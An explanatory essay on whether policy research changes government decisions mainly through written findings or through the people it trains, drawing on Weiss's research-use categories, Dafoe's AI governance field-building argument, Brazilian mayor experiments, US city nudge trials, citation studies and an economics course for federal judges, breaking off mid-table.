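# Does policy research shape outcomes mainly through the people it trains?

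## What does it mean to say that policy research works through people?

Policy research is study meant to inform public decisions. Researchers might estimate how much a new tax would raise, or test whether a job-training scheme gets anyone into work. Universities, think tanks, government offices and international bodies all do this work. The visible output is reports, articles, briefings and draft rules, but the work also trains people. Researchers learn a subject and become known for their expertise, and some go on to advise ministers or work in the offices they used to write for. Funders will spend their money differently depending on whether they think the reports or the people do more to change what governments do.

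It can be hard to tell whether a law came about because of a piece of research or because of the person who did it. In an invented example, an analyst at a research institute spends two years studying floods and finds that house buyers rarely learn that a property has flooded before. The analyst's report recommends a law that would make sellers disclose it. A civil servant in the housing ministry reads the report and copies the proposal into a briefing. A few months later the ministry hires the analyst, who redrafts the proposal when estate agents object, persuades the finance ministry to support it, and is still there when a new minister wants a policy to announce. The law passes.

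The report channel is influence through a written finding, argument or draft rule that decision-makers take up, whoever wrote it. For example, a civil servant who copies out an analyst's proposal would do the same if the analyst had moved abroad. The people channel is influence through people whom research has trained, selected, made credible or placed where officials make decisions. A programme can do well at one of these four things and achieve nothing at the others.

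Training is the most obvious way policy research works through people. The analyst learned from two years with the flood records which of the estate agents' objections were serious, and the training effect is whatever the analyst knew or decided differently as a result. Isolating it would require comparing the analyst with the same person without those two years.

Institutes select people as well as train them. Perhaps this one hired the analyst because the analyst was already stubborn, numerate and good with ministers. Then some of the ministry's later gain came from qualities the analyst had before joining the institute. This is a selection effect, and anyone who compares the institute's former staff with other officials will wrongly credit the institute with producing those qualities. Selection can still be valuable, since a ministry that can't tell good analysts from bad ones may gain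 a lot from another organisation's hiring. But a cheap, well-run competition might deliver the same benefit as an expensive two-year post.

Credentialing means giving a person recognised standing as an expert, apart from any skill gained. If the finance ministry returned the analyst's calls because the analyst's name was on the report's cover, an equally knowledgeable person without a publication would have waited longer for a reply. Placement, finally, means moving a person into a post in government, a company or an international body. To judge its effect, we compare that person with whoever would otherwise have had the job. If the runner-up would have pushed the same law through, hiring the analyst made no difference to whether it passed, however hard the analyst worked.

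All of these comparisons depend on what would have happened without the report, the person or the programme. Nobody can observe that, which is a major reason the argument has gone on so long.

### What counts as using research

The report channel is also ambiguous, because officials can "use" a report in quite different ways. Most scholars who try to classify these uses start from the work of Carol Weiss, who taught at Harvard. Her interest in the problem began in the 1960s, when the United States government asked her to evaluate a programme in its War on Poverty. She delivered three volumes and heard nothing back (Dale, *In Conversation*, 2003).

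The scheme now in common use has three categories. Instrumental use means that officials apply research directly to settle a particular decision, as when the civil servant in the flood case copies the disclosure rule from the report into a briefing. Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand a problem, as when those who had always thought of floods as weather begin to think of them as a matter of what buyers know. Symbolic use means that officials cite research to justify a choice they have already made, as when a minister who promised the law at the last election cites the report at a press conference.

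The study protocol *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* traces the scheme to a typology that Weiss developed and later scholars, notably Pelz, expanded. Weiss's list, as given in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), has instrumental use, conceptual use, "tactical" use (using evidence to support or attack a proposal) and "imposed" use, where a rule obliges officials to consult research, as when a budget office will fund only programmes with evidence behind them. Other writers added symbolic or ritual use, in which an organisation gathers information with no real intention of taking it seriously.

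Weiss's main claim was that instrumental use, the kind researchers usually hope for, is uncommon. In a 1979 paper, Weiss listed the conditions needed for a commissioned study to settle a decision. There must be a well-defined decision and people with the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have identified that information in advance. The research must then fit the circumstances of the choice, give a clear and well-supported answer, reach decision-makers while they are still considering the issue, make sense to them, and not conflict with strong political interests. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of the paper, quotes Weiss as calling this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". Weiss thought that studies with direct effects mostly influenced low-level, narrow decisions.

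Another, deeper reason is how organisations make decisions. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, Carol Weiss argued that many decisions never take place as events. Officials in different offices take small steps, each of which rules out an option or two, and people recognise the result as a policy only afterwards. People who don't know they are deciding don't look for evidence. They act on what they already know, so research can affect them only if its findings are already part of what everybody in the office takes for granted.

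Weiss called the process by which findings get there "enlightenment". Concepts and generalisations from many studies gradually enter the conversation of officials, journalists and lobbyists, and over some years the terms of the debate shift. Weiss wrote in a 1977 article that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, quotes this with approval.

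The American drug-prevention programme DARE suggests how slowly research can influence policy. Uniformed police officers spent an hour a week teaching children in the last years of elementary school how to refuse drugs, and at its height between 60% and 80% of school districts ran the programme. Evaluations then began to show that it made children no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Weiss and colleagues interviewed decision-makers in sixteen districts, four in each of four states where researchers had run a statewide randomised evaluation. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation’s Impact*, some districts kept the programme because they liked what it did for relations between the police and the schools, and had never expected much effect on drug use. Yet about eight years after the first negative results, many districts had cut it back or dropped it. Weiss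 read this as enlightenment finally having an effect. But teenage drug use had also stopped feeling like a crisis by then, and that alone would have made the programme easier to drop.

Weiss also didn't think slow influence was always good. Ideas that spread gradually lose their qualifications, and some were wrong to begin with. The National Research Council quotes Weiss's warning that the process may come to resemble "endarkenment". Influence therefore shouldn't be counted as success in itself, since a researcher can change how officials across a ministry think and leave them believing something false.

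The three categories are easier to define than to apply. The review *Looking both ways* treats instrumental and conceptual use as at least potentially measurable, but symbolic use as hard to detect, because officials may not admit to it or may not notice they are doing it. The categories also overlap. In *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) surveyed 833 government officials and found that all three kinds of use played a significant role at the same time.

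Weiss's categories describe what an official did with research but leave open how it reached them. Conceptual use can come through either of the two channels. An official may come to see floods differently after reading about them, or after six months working beside someone who spent two years studying them. Weiss was well aware of the second possibility, observing that most policy actors are busy, give reading low priority, and rely on what they already know or what people they trust tell them. They depend on their aides to keep them informed. Sometimes hiring new people determines what an organisation can do. In the US Congress, where enlightenment was much less common than in the bureaucracy, the MIT OpenCourseWare notes put members' reading at around ten and a half minutes a day and describe a face-to-face, oral culture. In the interview with Dale, Weiss also said that research builds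 the capability of researchers, institutions and even whole countries, which is a people effect.

This complicates measurement. A survey that asks officials which reports they have used will record the influence of reports but miss that of colleagues. If an official remembers that a study lay behind a colleague's advice, the survey may even count the colleague's influence as "conceptual use of research". The reverse error is just as easy to make, because an adviser who wins an argument by showing the minister a good paper will probably remember winning and forget the paper. Contact between researchers and officials also seems to change how research is used. *Looking for interaction*, a survey of Dutch local health officials, found that conceptual use was the most common kind, but that instrumental and symbolic use were more common where officials had taken part in the research themselves.

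### Dafoe's case for people over products

Weiss did not estimate the relative size of the channels, but Allan Dafoe put a number on it. Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then at Oxford, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin later introduced him as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe defines AI governance as being about how people can best manage the arrival of advanced AI, including who makes the decisions and through which institutions. He wrote *AI Governance* (2020) mainly for readers who worry about the long-term risks of that transition and who had to decide what kind of research to fund.

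The argument starts from what Dafoe calls the asset-decision model, in which research first produces assets that later help people make important decisions well. The decision-maker might be an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or a head of state. The assets might be technical solutions or strategic insights, but they might also be a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent and well-motivated advisers, or the credibility and connections that get such advisers a hearing.

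Dafoe uses "product model" for the view that nearly all of research's value lies in one kind of asset, the answer to a specific important question. He thinks the model fits applied research with a well-defined goal. Funders of COVID-19 vaccine research, for example, could judge the work by whether it produced a vaccine. But he also thinks the model is popular partly because grant applicants benefit from telling a concrete story about what their work will deliver, and because researchers' careers depend on publications.

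Against it Dafoe sets the field building model, in which most of the value comes from what research does to the group of people who care about the subject. He lists five assets besides the research product:

- people with diverse expertise who turn their attention to AI governance;
- greater competence among the researchers, as a by-product of doing the research;
- intellectual authority and prestige for individuals with thoughtful views on long-term risk;
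- a larger field, with wider networks, better access to talent, clearer career routes and more room for juniors;
- the screening, training, credentialing and placing of junior researchers.

The last item contains all four parts of the people channel. Dafoe estimated that these other assets make up most of the value of AI governance research, "perhaps ~80%". In a footnote, he gave the written product a larger share of the value of AI safety research (the technical work of making AI systems safe), though still less than half.

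One reason policy research works so much through people is uncertainty about which problems will arise. Dafoe did not know whether the dangers would come from a single superintelligent system, from a crowded "ecology" of AI services, or from AI as a general-purpose technology that unsettles economies and militaries much as electricity did. A written answer to one version of the problem may be useless for the others, but a capable person can switch between them. He predicted that trying to draw up a blueprint for the international control of AI many years in advance was almost guaranteed to fail, but thought the people who tried would still learn something. The other reason is that much of what researchers learn is never written down. Dafoe says that he had learned a great deal about international control from reading, research and conversation, and that he could not easily put it in writing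 but could draw on it when a particular situation arose.

He argues that the best way to build the field may still be for most people to concentrate on producing good research, so he does not conclude that institutes should write less and recruit more. He compares this to government funding of basic science. Committees award grants on the merits of the proposals, but the case for having grants rests heavily on by-products such as trained people, talent networks and a country's ability to absorb new science. On this view, a good paper is worth writing partly because the writer becomes an expert by writing it, and others can recognize that expertise by reading it. AI policy fellowships apply the same reasoning more directly.

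Dafoe's main illustration is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. H.G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched what they would do to world politics, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see the danger of an arms race early. But the outcome in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that no one could have planned for: Soviet and American bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical facts of making a bomb, the rules of the new United Nations, and the characters of a few men. Dafoe concludes that experts should be available across a wide range of subjects, ready to adapt what they know to the problem that arises, and trusted by those with power "in the room".

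Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount the episode in detail in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, authorised a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study the problem. The committee asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to draft a proposal, and by March it had a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Los Alamos National Laboratory cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that the report's philosophy was largely rooted in Oppenheimer's own beliefs about what control had to rest on. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, then made important changes and presented the result in June as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan, and by the end of the year the talks had failed.

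Individuals shaped the proposal at every stage, and Dafoe thinks Baruch made it worse. It is less clear that people matter more than reports. Oppenheimer's group used its expertise to produce a report. Wells, whom Dafoe credits with alerting Szilard, had no access to the meetings where officials made decisions about atomic weapons. His writing influenced events decades later, much as Weiss would have expected. It also may be that nobody could have changed the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They point to the two powers' conflicting interests around the world and their distrust of each other since early 1945. A more gifted advocate than Baruch might have presented a better plan and still been refused. Dafoe later told Wiblin more generally that history is not simply the sum of everyone's efforts, and that the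 system sometimes pushes back as hard as anyone pushes it.

According to the same study, technical experts had real power to shape the proposals, but they needed political skill to use it, and their opponents could dismiss them as naive. Two years of research do not obviously teach that skill. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is close to a single observation and that AI differs from the bomb in important ways. For example, private companies rather than states are doing most of the development.

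The 80% figure is Dafoe's own estimate, qualified with "perhaps" and not based on data. He gives no method for weighing an adviser against an article. He is right that researchers have reasons to talk up their products, but as the founder of a research centre, he also has reasons to think well of what such centres do for people.

The scope of the other 20% is also less clear than it looks. Dafoe defines the "product" narrowly, as an answer to a specific question. Suppose an official who has never met an AI governance researcher reads several papers and gradually comes to see the subject differently. This is influence through the report channel, in Weiss's conceptual mode, but it doesn't quite fit Dafoe's definition of the product. It isn't among his five other assets either, although his longer list of things that research can supply includes "shared perception of risks". Depending on how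 one classifies such cases, the report channel's share could be well above 20% without any change in Dafoe's views.

Dafoe also qualifies his estimate. In a footnote to his description of the field building model, he concedes that the product model becomes more appropriate as particular governance problems come into focus, become urgent and demand a written solution. His extreme case is drafting a constitution for an important new institution, and even there he expects the experts' tacit knowledge to play a critical role. The estimate therefore applies to a young field in 2020 that did not yet know which problems it would face, and it should fall as legislators start asking for written solutions.

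### Why "mainly" is hard to pin down

Even if someone had the data, there would still be a problem, because reports and people are often complements, meaning that each does more when the other is present. In Dafoe's nuclear story, the experts needed a plan to argue for, and the plan needed a competent advocate. Similarly, in the flood case, a report is dropped at the first objection if nobody inside the ministry defends it, and an adviser with no evidence to point to has no more influence than anyone else in the meeting.

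Put some invented numbers on the flood law.

| What the ministry has | Chance that the law passes |
|---|---|
| Neither report nor adviser | 5% |
| The report alone | 10% |
| The adviser alone | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

With both the adviser and the report in place, the chance is 40%. Without the adviser, it drops to 10%, so the adviser added 30 percentage points. Without the report, it also drops to 10%, so the report added 30 points as well. These contributions sum to 60 points, although the adviser and the report together raised the chance by only 35. An institute can correctly tell its funders that the report added 30 points, and a fellowship can correctly tell its own funders the same about the adviser.

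Starting with neither the report nor the adviser creates the opposite problem. The report alone adds 5 points, and so does the adviser alone, so 25 of the 35 points can't be credited to either one.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total. It averages what the adviser and the report each add over the two orders in which they could arrive. The adviser adds 5 points when first and 30 when second, for an average of 17.5. The report gets the same, so the shares sum to 35. This even split is a convention for dividing credit fairly, and a funder who used it to guide spending could go badly wrong. If the ministry already employs a good adviser, a report is worth 30 points and a second adviser perhaps nothing. If it already has good reports that nobody champions, an adviser is the better purchase. So even if most of the credit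 for past results belongs to people, funding people might be the wrong use of the next grant.

The costs of the report and the analyst's knowledge are also as hard to separate as their benefits. The institute's flood study produced both, so a funder could not have bought one without paying for most of the other. This is joint production, and it is what Dafoe has in mind when he recommends good research as a way to build a field. This would be true even if the report and the knowledge were not complements at all in the ministry.

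Under the averaging rule, the gap between the two shares always equals the gap between what each input achieves alone. If *a* is the chance of passage with the adviser alone, *r* with the report alone, *n* with neither and *b* with both, then the adviser's share is half of (*a* − *n*) + (*b* − *r*) and the report's is half of (*r* − *n*) + (*b* − *a*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves *a* − *r*. In the flood case, an 80% share for the adviser would mean 28 of the 35 points, against 7 for the report, a gap of 21. If the law still passes 10% of the time with the report alone, it would have to pass 31% of the time with the adviser alone, most of the way to the 40% with both.

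Anyone defending a figure like Dafoe's on these terms has to make the fairly strong assumption that good people would get most of the result without the written work. Two kinds of cases would test this assumption, those where findings reached officials without an insider to promote them and those where trained people took office without a particular report to draw on.

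## How often does a written finding change policy by itself?

Researchers can test whether written findings change policy by giving a finding to some officials but not others and checking later who acted on it. The officials who didn't receive it show what would have happened without it, a comparison that most stories about influential reports lack. The most useful test so far is in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have wide control over local schools, clinics and taxes, so a mayor who believes a finding can usually act on it. The researchers met the mayors at conferences run by the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains local leaders and lobbies for them.

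### Do officials believe what they read?

The experiment on beliefs involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities. In a half-hour exercise on a tablet between conference sessions, each official first guessed how much a programme to improve young children's cognitive skills would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real evaluation of such a programme, knowing only where it took place and how large its sample was. The four evaluations were from Jamaica (130 participants), Michigan (123), Colombia (1,420) and the United States as a whole (4,667).

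Each official had 100 tickets for a lottery with a trip to the United States as the prize, and could keep them or spend them on a study's result. The official named the most they would pay, and the tablet drew a price at random. If the price was lower than the bid, the official bought the result at that price, so nobody gained by misstating what it was worth to them. Almost everyone bid something, and the average bid was 45 tickets, or about US$36 judging by how officials traded tickets for shop gift cards. Officials bid about 9% more for the large studies, but no more for studies from developing countries than for American ones.

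The price was usually zero, so at least 80% of officials saw a result however little they had bid. They then guessed again. Hjort and colleagues modelled the new guess as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − *π*) × old belief + *π* × study result

Here *π* is the weight on the study, and it came out at about one third. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then saw a result of 0.1 would typically have come down to about 0.3. (An extra year of high school in Brazil is worth about 0.2.)

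Individual officials varied widely around that average. Some 28% did not change their guess at all, and 15% moved away from the study's result. Part of this is noise, because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1 and would have missed small changes. Officials also paid too little attention to sample size. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bayes' rule implies that they should have given the Colombian study about eleven times as much weight as the Jamaican one, relative to their prior beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

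Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found something similar among people attending development-bank workshops, who read about a hypothetical study. Hjort and colleagues report that the median workshop participant gave the study a weight of one half, and that participants reacted too little to how precise its estimate was. They also responded more to good news about a programme than to bad, a bias the Brazilian officials did not show. Toma and Bell asked 192 employees of 22 US federal agencies to value five imaginary programmes in health, education and international development. Studies like these are good at isolating how people weigh evidence, but participants don't have to act on their answers.

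At the end of the Brazilian experiment, officials could bid for practical advice on setting up an early childhood programme. Those whom the studies had made more optimistic bid more. Bidding for advice is closer to action than a change in opinion, but it is still far from putting a programme in place.

### One session on one cheap policy

The second experiment measured what mayors did. In October and November 2016, 1,818 newly elected or re-elected mayors attended a conference in Brasília. The researchers picked 881 of them at random and invited them, by email and text message, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. About 38% came. A local instructor explained what an impact evaluation is and presented evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay taxes. In Peru, for instance, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and a reminder that also said most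 people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors left with a printed brief.

Interviewers who did not know which group each mayor had been in telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81% of them. In the control group, 32% were sending some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the result falls just short of statistical significance at the conventional 5% level.

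The 10-point figure applies to mayors who attended. Those who chose a session on tax were probably keener on tax collection to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would have mixed that difference with the effect of attending. Hjort and colleagues used the random invitation to isolate that effect. Averaged over all the invited mayors, including the majority who stayed away, the gain is about four points.

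Finance officials, who had less reason than mayors to exaggerate, gave almost the same answer as the whole sample. Their beliefs about how well reminders worked had also become more accurate, although the researchers had invited only the mayors. The finding had evidently spread within the town hall, perhaps because the mayors brought home a brief they could pass on.

It is harder to say what persuaded them. Some mayors may have learned only that reminder letters exist, or come away thinking more about tax. The experiment also can't rule out that a bare recommendation, with no evidence behind it, would have worked just as well. But the session had no effect on whether municipalities offered financial incentives for paying on time, which counts against a general burst of enthusiasm as the explanation.

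An experienced speaker presented this finding to the mayors at a trusted organisation's conference, in a talk that carried the names of well-known universities, and took questions for fifteen minutes. Invited mayors who did not attend later got an email with a link to the brief, and relatively few links were clicked. This still belongs to the report channel, because any competent speaker could have given the talk and nobody went to work in a town hall afterwards. But it is evidence about findings that someone actively delivers. Who delivers them matters too. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (Garcia-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) showed that in Spain, identical information raised adoption only if it came from an institution that was not on the opposite side politically.

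Reminder letters are also about as easy a policy to adopt as researchers could have chosen. They cost little, bring in money, and a mayor can order them with little opposition. A third of municipalities already used them, so the idea was familiar and carried little risk. They meet nearly all of Weiss's conditions for research to settle a decision directly. An early childhood programme would need staff and money every year, so a mayor might fully accept the evaluation and still be unable to afford the programme. Ten points is probably closer to the largest effect a single briefing can have than to its usual effect.

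Still, a small effect can be worthwhile if it is easy to repeat. With an effect of 10 percentage points, about ten mayors have to attend for one more municipality to adopt the letters, and one instructor can brief hundreds of mayors in a few days. A skilled adviser might do far more for a municipality but can only work with one at a time.

### Seventy-three trials in American cities

Even a city that commissions its own evidence may not use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. The team is a "nudge unit", which tries to change behaviour through small changes to how governments communicate. In a typical trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the city's usual letter and others got a simpler one. On average,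 the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

These trials had even more in their favour than the Brazilian briefing. The evidence came from the city's own residents, and city staff had helped design the messages. Legal and political objections had mostly come up before the trials began. Afterwards the nudge unit wrote a short, non-technical report and presented the results to the city.

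Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking every department whether it had used any of the tested messages since its trial. Departments had done so after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The table gives adoption rates for different groups of trials. Some of the counts come from the researchers' summary for practitioners.

| What differed between the trials | Share adopted | Statistically significant difference? |
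|---|---|---|
| Result was zero or negative / positive but not significant / positive and significant | 25% (4 of 16) / 25% (6 of 24) / 30% (10 of 33) | No |
| Effect in the smallest / middle / largest third | 17% / 28% / 38% | No |
| City's original contact had left / still worked there | 19% / 33% | No (*p* = 0.12) |
| Smaller / larger city | 22% / 32% | No |
| Message was new / city already sent it | 12% (6 of 52) / 67% (14 of 21) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |

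Cities were almost as likely to keep a message that had failed its test as one that had passed. They seem to have kept messages with larger effects slightly more often, but with 73 trials the difference could easily be chance. The only clear difference was that cities usually kept new wording in a message they already sent, but usually dropped messages created for the trial. That gap was 55 percentage points, whereas 118 researchers, nudge-unit staff and others had predicted 11 on average before seeing the results.

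These trials come closest to testing whether research influences policy through people in the comparison between departments that kept staff from the original trial and those that didn't, but the result is largely inconclusive. In a regression controlling for other features of the city, keeping at least one original staff member was associated with 13 points higher adoption, with a standard error of 8. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no effect to one of almost 30 points. Controlling for the strength of the evidence and the trial's design as well lowers the estimate to 7 points. The measure is also crude, because it counts anyone who worked on the trial and stayed, whether or not they cared about the result or had the authority to act on it.

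#### Why routines mattered more

DellaVigna and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting adoption into two decisions, whether to send a message at all and what to put in it. A city that posts a business-tax notice every year already has the staff, address list and postage budget to send it, so changing a paragraph takes almost no extra work or money. A reminder invented for a trial has no such arrangements in place, and once the trial is over someone must find the staff time to keep sending it.

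What happened to the new messages fits this account. Cities that didn't adopt one sent nothing after the trial, rather than going back to a wording they liked better. In many of these cases, no one may ever have actively rejected the finding, much as Weiss described decisions that no one recognises as decisions. Forgetting doesn't seem to have been the main problem, at least among staff who stayed. Of 15 staff contacts who remembered a trial's results years later, 14 had them right.

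Printing and postage are not the main explanation for the gap, which was almost the same for digital messages that cost next to nothing to send. The gap also persisted between trials within the same city, so differences in how well cities are run can't fully explain it. But nobody assigned trials at random to new or existing messages, and departments that already wrote to residents may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

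The evidence seems to have mattered more where a routine already existed. Among messages that cities already sent, they adopted nine of the ten that had produced a statistically significant improvement, compared with five of the eleven that hadn't. With 21 trials, this is only suggestive. When cities had tested several versions and adopted one, they chose the most effective in five cases out of six.

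Cities gained an average of 0.89 percentage points per trial. They would have gained 2.70 if they had adopted every nudge with a positive effect and the effects had lasted. Most of the shortfall came from new messages, including two that had improved results by more than 20 points before the cities stopped sending them.

The same thing may have happened in Brazil. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of attending municipalities that already sent tax letters to adopt the full recommended wording, but only 3% of the others. The 42% estimate is very imprecise, and a different model of how mayors responded fits the data about as well.

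DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city officials what would help them adopt a nudge that had worked. Some came from cities that had failed to adopt one, and others had no involvement in the trials. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last. One respondent explained that evaluation was an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs, so unless a manager expected it, "it falls off their priority list". This supports the case for the importance of people, but specifically those with the authority to decide what their staff spend time on. An analyst who knows the research thoroughly but sits three levels below that manager might not have got many of these letters adopted.

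The 27% figure leaves out some of what cities learned. One department stopped sending the text reminders it had tested for court hearings but began using similar wording for citations. Other cities went on to run their own trials. DellaVigna and colleagues found such broader adoption in 22% of cases. It was more common after trials with statistically significant results, but was unrelated to whether the original message was new. This evidence is weaker because it relies on what staff happened to mention. If it is right, findings had more influence on how officials approached the next problem than on whether they kept using the message they had tested.

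In other ways, 27% is a generous estimate of how often a written finding changes policy by itself. Behavioural scientists had worked alongside city staff for months, which is far more contact than most reports involve. There was also no comparison group of similar departments that hadn't run a trial, so some cities might have simplified their letters anyway.

### What citations in policy documents can show

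Experiments on officials have mostly dealt with small, cheap policies, because those are the ones researchers can randomise. For larger policies, many scholars turn to citations. They can use Overton, a database of more than six million documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks, to count the academic papers that these documents cite.

Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann (2025), in *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy*, searched for citations in policy documents to 43,413 papers from 41 journals of public policy and administration, a field whose journals often have the stated aim of helping practitioners. Policy documents had cited 12,829 of the papers (about 30%) at least once. Earlier work found such citations to only 0.5% of all journal articles and 2% of those on climate change, but it used a different database that may have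 covered fewer documents.

Many of the citations are in documents that are not closely tied to any decision. Compared with their shares of the whole database, think tanks and international organisations produce a much larger share of the documents that cite this research, and governments a much smaller one. Overton counts the US National Bureau of Economic Research and Germany's Institute of Labor Economics as think tanks. Both publish academic working papers, so some "policy citations" are one economist citing another. Within governments, a ministerial note is much closer to the decision than a long technical review, but the review will have a reference list and the note may not.

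A citation shows that whoever wrote a document knew of a paper, or at least of its title, but not that anyone read the paper or that the document would have been different without it. Haunschild and colleagues warn that citations can't separate genuine use from "window dressing", which Weiss calls symbolic use. Citations can also miss real influence. In the flood example, the civil servant copies the disclosure rule into a briefing without a footnote, so there is no citation even though the report changed the law.

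Citation counts are more useful for comparing groups that write similar documents. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compared how Democrats and Republicans cite science in the US federal government and in ideological think tanks. Democrats cited it nearly twice as often in congressional committees and five times as often in think tanks (Ruiz-Branch, *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science*). Formatting differences are unlikely to explain gaps that large. But the gaps may exaggerate the difference in what each side knows, because a party that gains less by appearing scientific has less reason to cite the research it uses.

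The two parties also cite different papers. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked at congressional reports and hearings and at publications from 121 think tanks. Only 6.7% of the nearly 200,000 papers cited there had citations from both sides, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. Some of that separation arises because the papers averaged just over two citations each (about 425,000 in all), and a paper cited only once can't be cited by both sides. The overlap also varies by subject. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas says that Democrats and Republicans cite some of the same economists on tax, but share little on race, gender or climate. A finding on one of those subjects may reach only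 the officials already inclined to accept it.

Citations and surveys can also give different impressions of how officials use research. In surveys cited by Haunschild and colleagues, policymakers ranked academic literature among their least common sources and said they preferred to ask colleagues or experts. Yet when Vilkins and Grant examined more than 4,500 references in publications from eight Australian government departments, journal articles were among the most common sources. Both could be accurate, since an official may learn what a study found from a colleague and look up the article only when the document needs a reference.

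## Does training officials change the decisions they make?

The Brazilian mayors spent 45 minutes on a single finding, whereas a training course is meant to change how officials reason about later decisions, including ones the teachers never discussed. This effect is hard to measure because officials usually choose their own courses, and a judge who signs up for two weeks of economics may already think like an economist.

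The best evidence is *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026), a study of an economics course that almost half of US federal judges took between 1976 and 1999. Judges suit this kind of study well because they hold office for life, decide many cases before and after a course, and publish their reasons.

### Two weeks of economics by the beach

Henry Manne, who organised the course, was a leader of law and economics, a movement that judges legal rules largely by their costs and benefits. For example, it holds that a company should pay $1,000 for a safety rail that removes a 1% chance of a $200,000 injury, because the expected loss is $2,000. Manne's Law and Economics Center, then at the University of Miami, paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families.

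The money came largely from corporations and pro-business foundations. In the October 2024 manuscript of *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash and colleagues quote Manne's account of writing to eleven major corporations with a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust, the law against monopolies. Ten sent $10,000 each within a few weeks, and the eleventh paid a little later.

The teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, economists with opposing politics. According to a former director, Friedman always started with the legalisation of recreational drugs, Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and Orley Ashenfelter showed how to predict the quality of wine from the weather, then held a tasting. The political balance was partly for show. George Priest, another regular instructor, recalled that Manne kept the liberal economists to safe subjects such as supply and demand.

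Any federal judge could apply, and the centre gave out places in order of application because Manne wanted to avoid suspicion that he was recruiting judges whom particular donors hoped to reach. Appointees of both parties attended, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg later thanked the course for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". From 1977 until the late 1980s there were more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for a later session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on luck, which makes the course useful to researchers.

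### How the comparison works

Suppose judges Adams and Brown sit on the same court, and Adams takes the course in 1980 and Brown in 1984. Adams votes against regulatory agencies in 40% of cases before 1980 and in 55% in the three years afterwards. Over the same period, Brown, who has not yet taken the course, goes from 45% to 50%. Subtracting Brown's 5-point rise from Adams's 15-point rise gives an estimated effect of 10 percentage points.

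Comparing Adams with the earlier Adams removes everything about the judge that stays the same, such as party and upbringing. Subtracting Brown's change removes whatever was happening to the whole court, such as a new statute. Ash and colleagues make all these comparisons at once with a regression, which in words is:

vote = judge's usual level + court's level that year + *γ* × (1 if the judge has taken the course, otherwise 0) + error

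The effect of the course is *γ*.

The method would still fail if the course changed which cases a judge heard. Adams might come home interested in economics and take more cases in which the agency had a weak argument. Adams would then vote against agencies more often, even if the course hadn't changed Adams's thinking. But federal courts assign cases more or less at random, so in any one year Adams and Brown should face a similar mix. Ash and colleagues found that trained judges were no more likely than before to sit on economics cases or to write the opinions in them.

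The study excludes judges who never attended because they already differed from future attenders before the course, and their decisions were following a different trend. This avoids mistaking those differences for an effect of the course, but the results can't show how the half of the judiciary that never attended would have responded. They also show little about the long run, because later attenders eventually take the course too and stop being a useful comparison.

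### What changed after the course

The data cover about 200,000 decisions by the circuit courts, which hear appeals and usually make the final ruling, and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts, which hold trials. The table gives the manuscript's main estimates.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in circuit opinions | +0.3 standard deviations (about +0.5 before 1987) | Fades in the long run |
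| Votes against labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | +16 to 17 percentage points | Votes were already shifting before attendance |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | +30 points within six years; +5 on the lowest estimate | Experts had coded only 5% of cases |
| Prison sentence imposed | +6 points | Data start in 1992, after the queue had gone |
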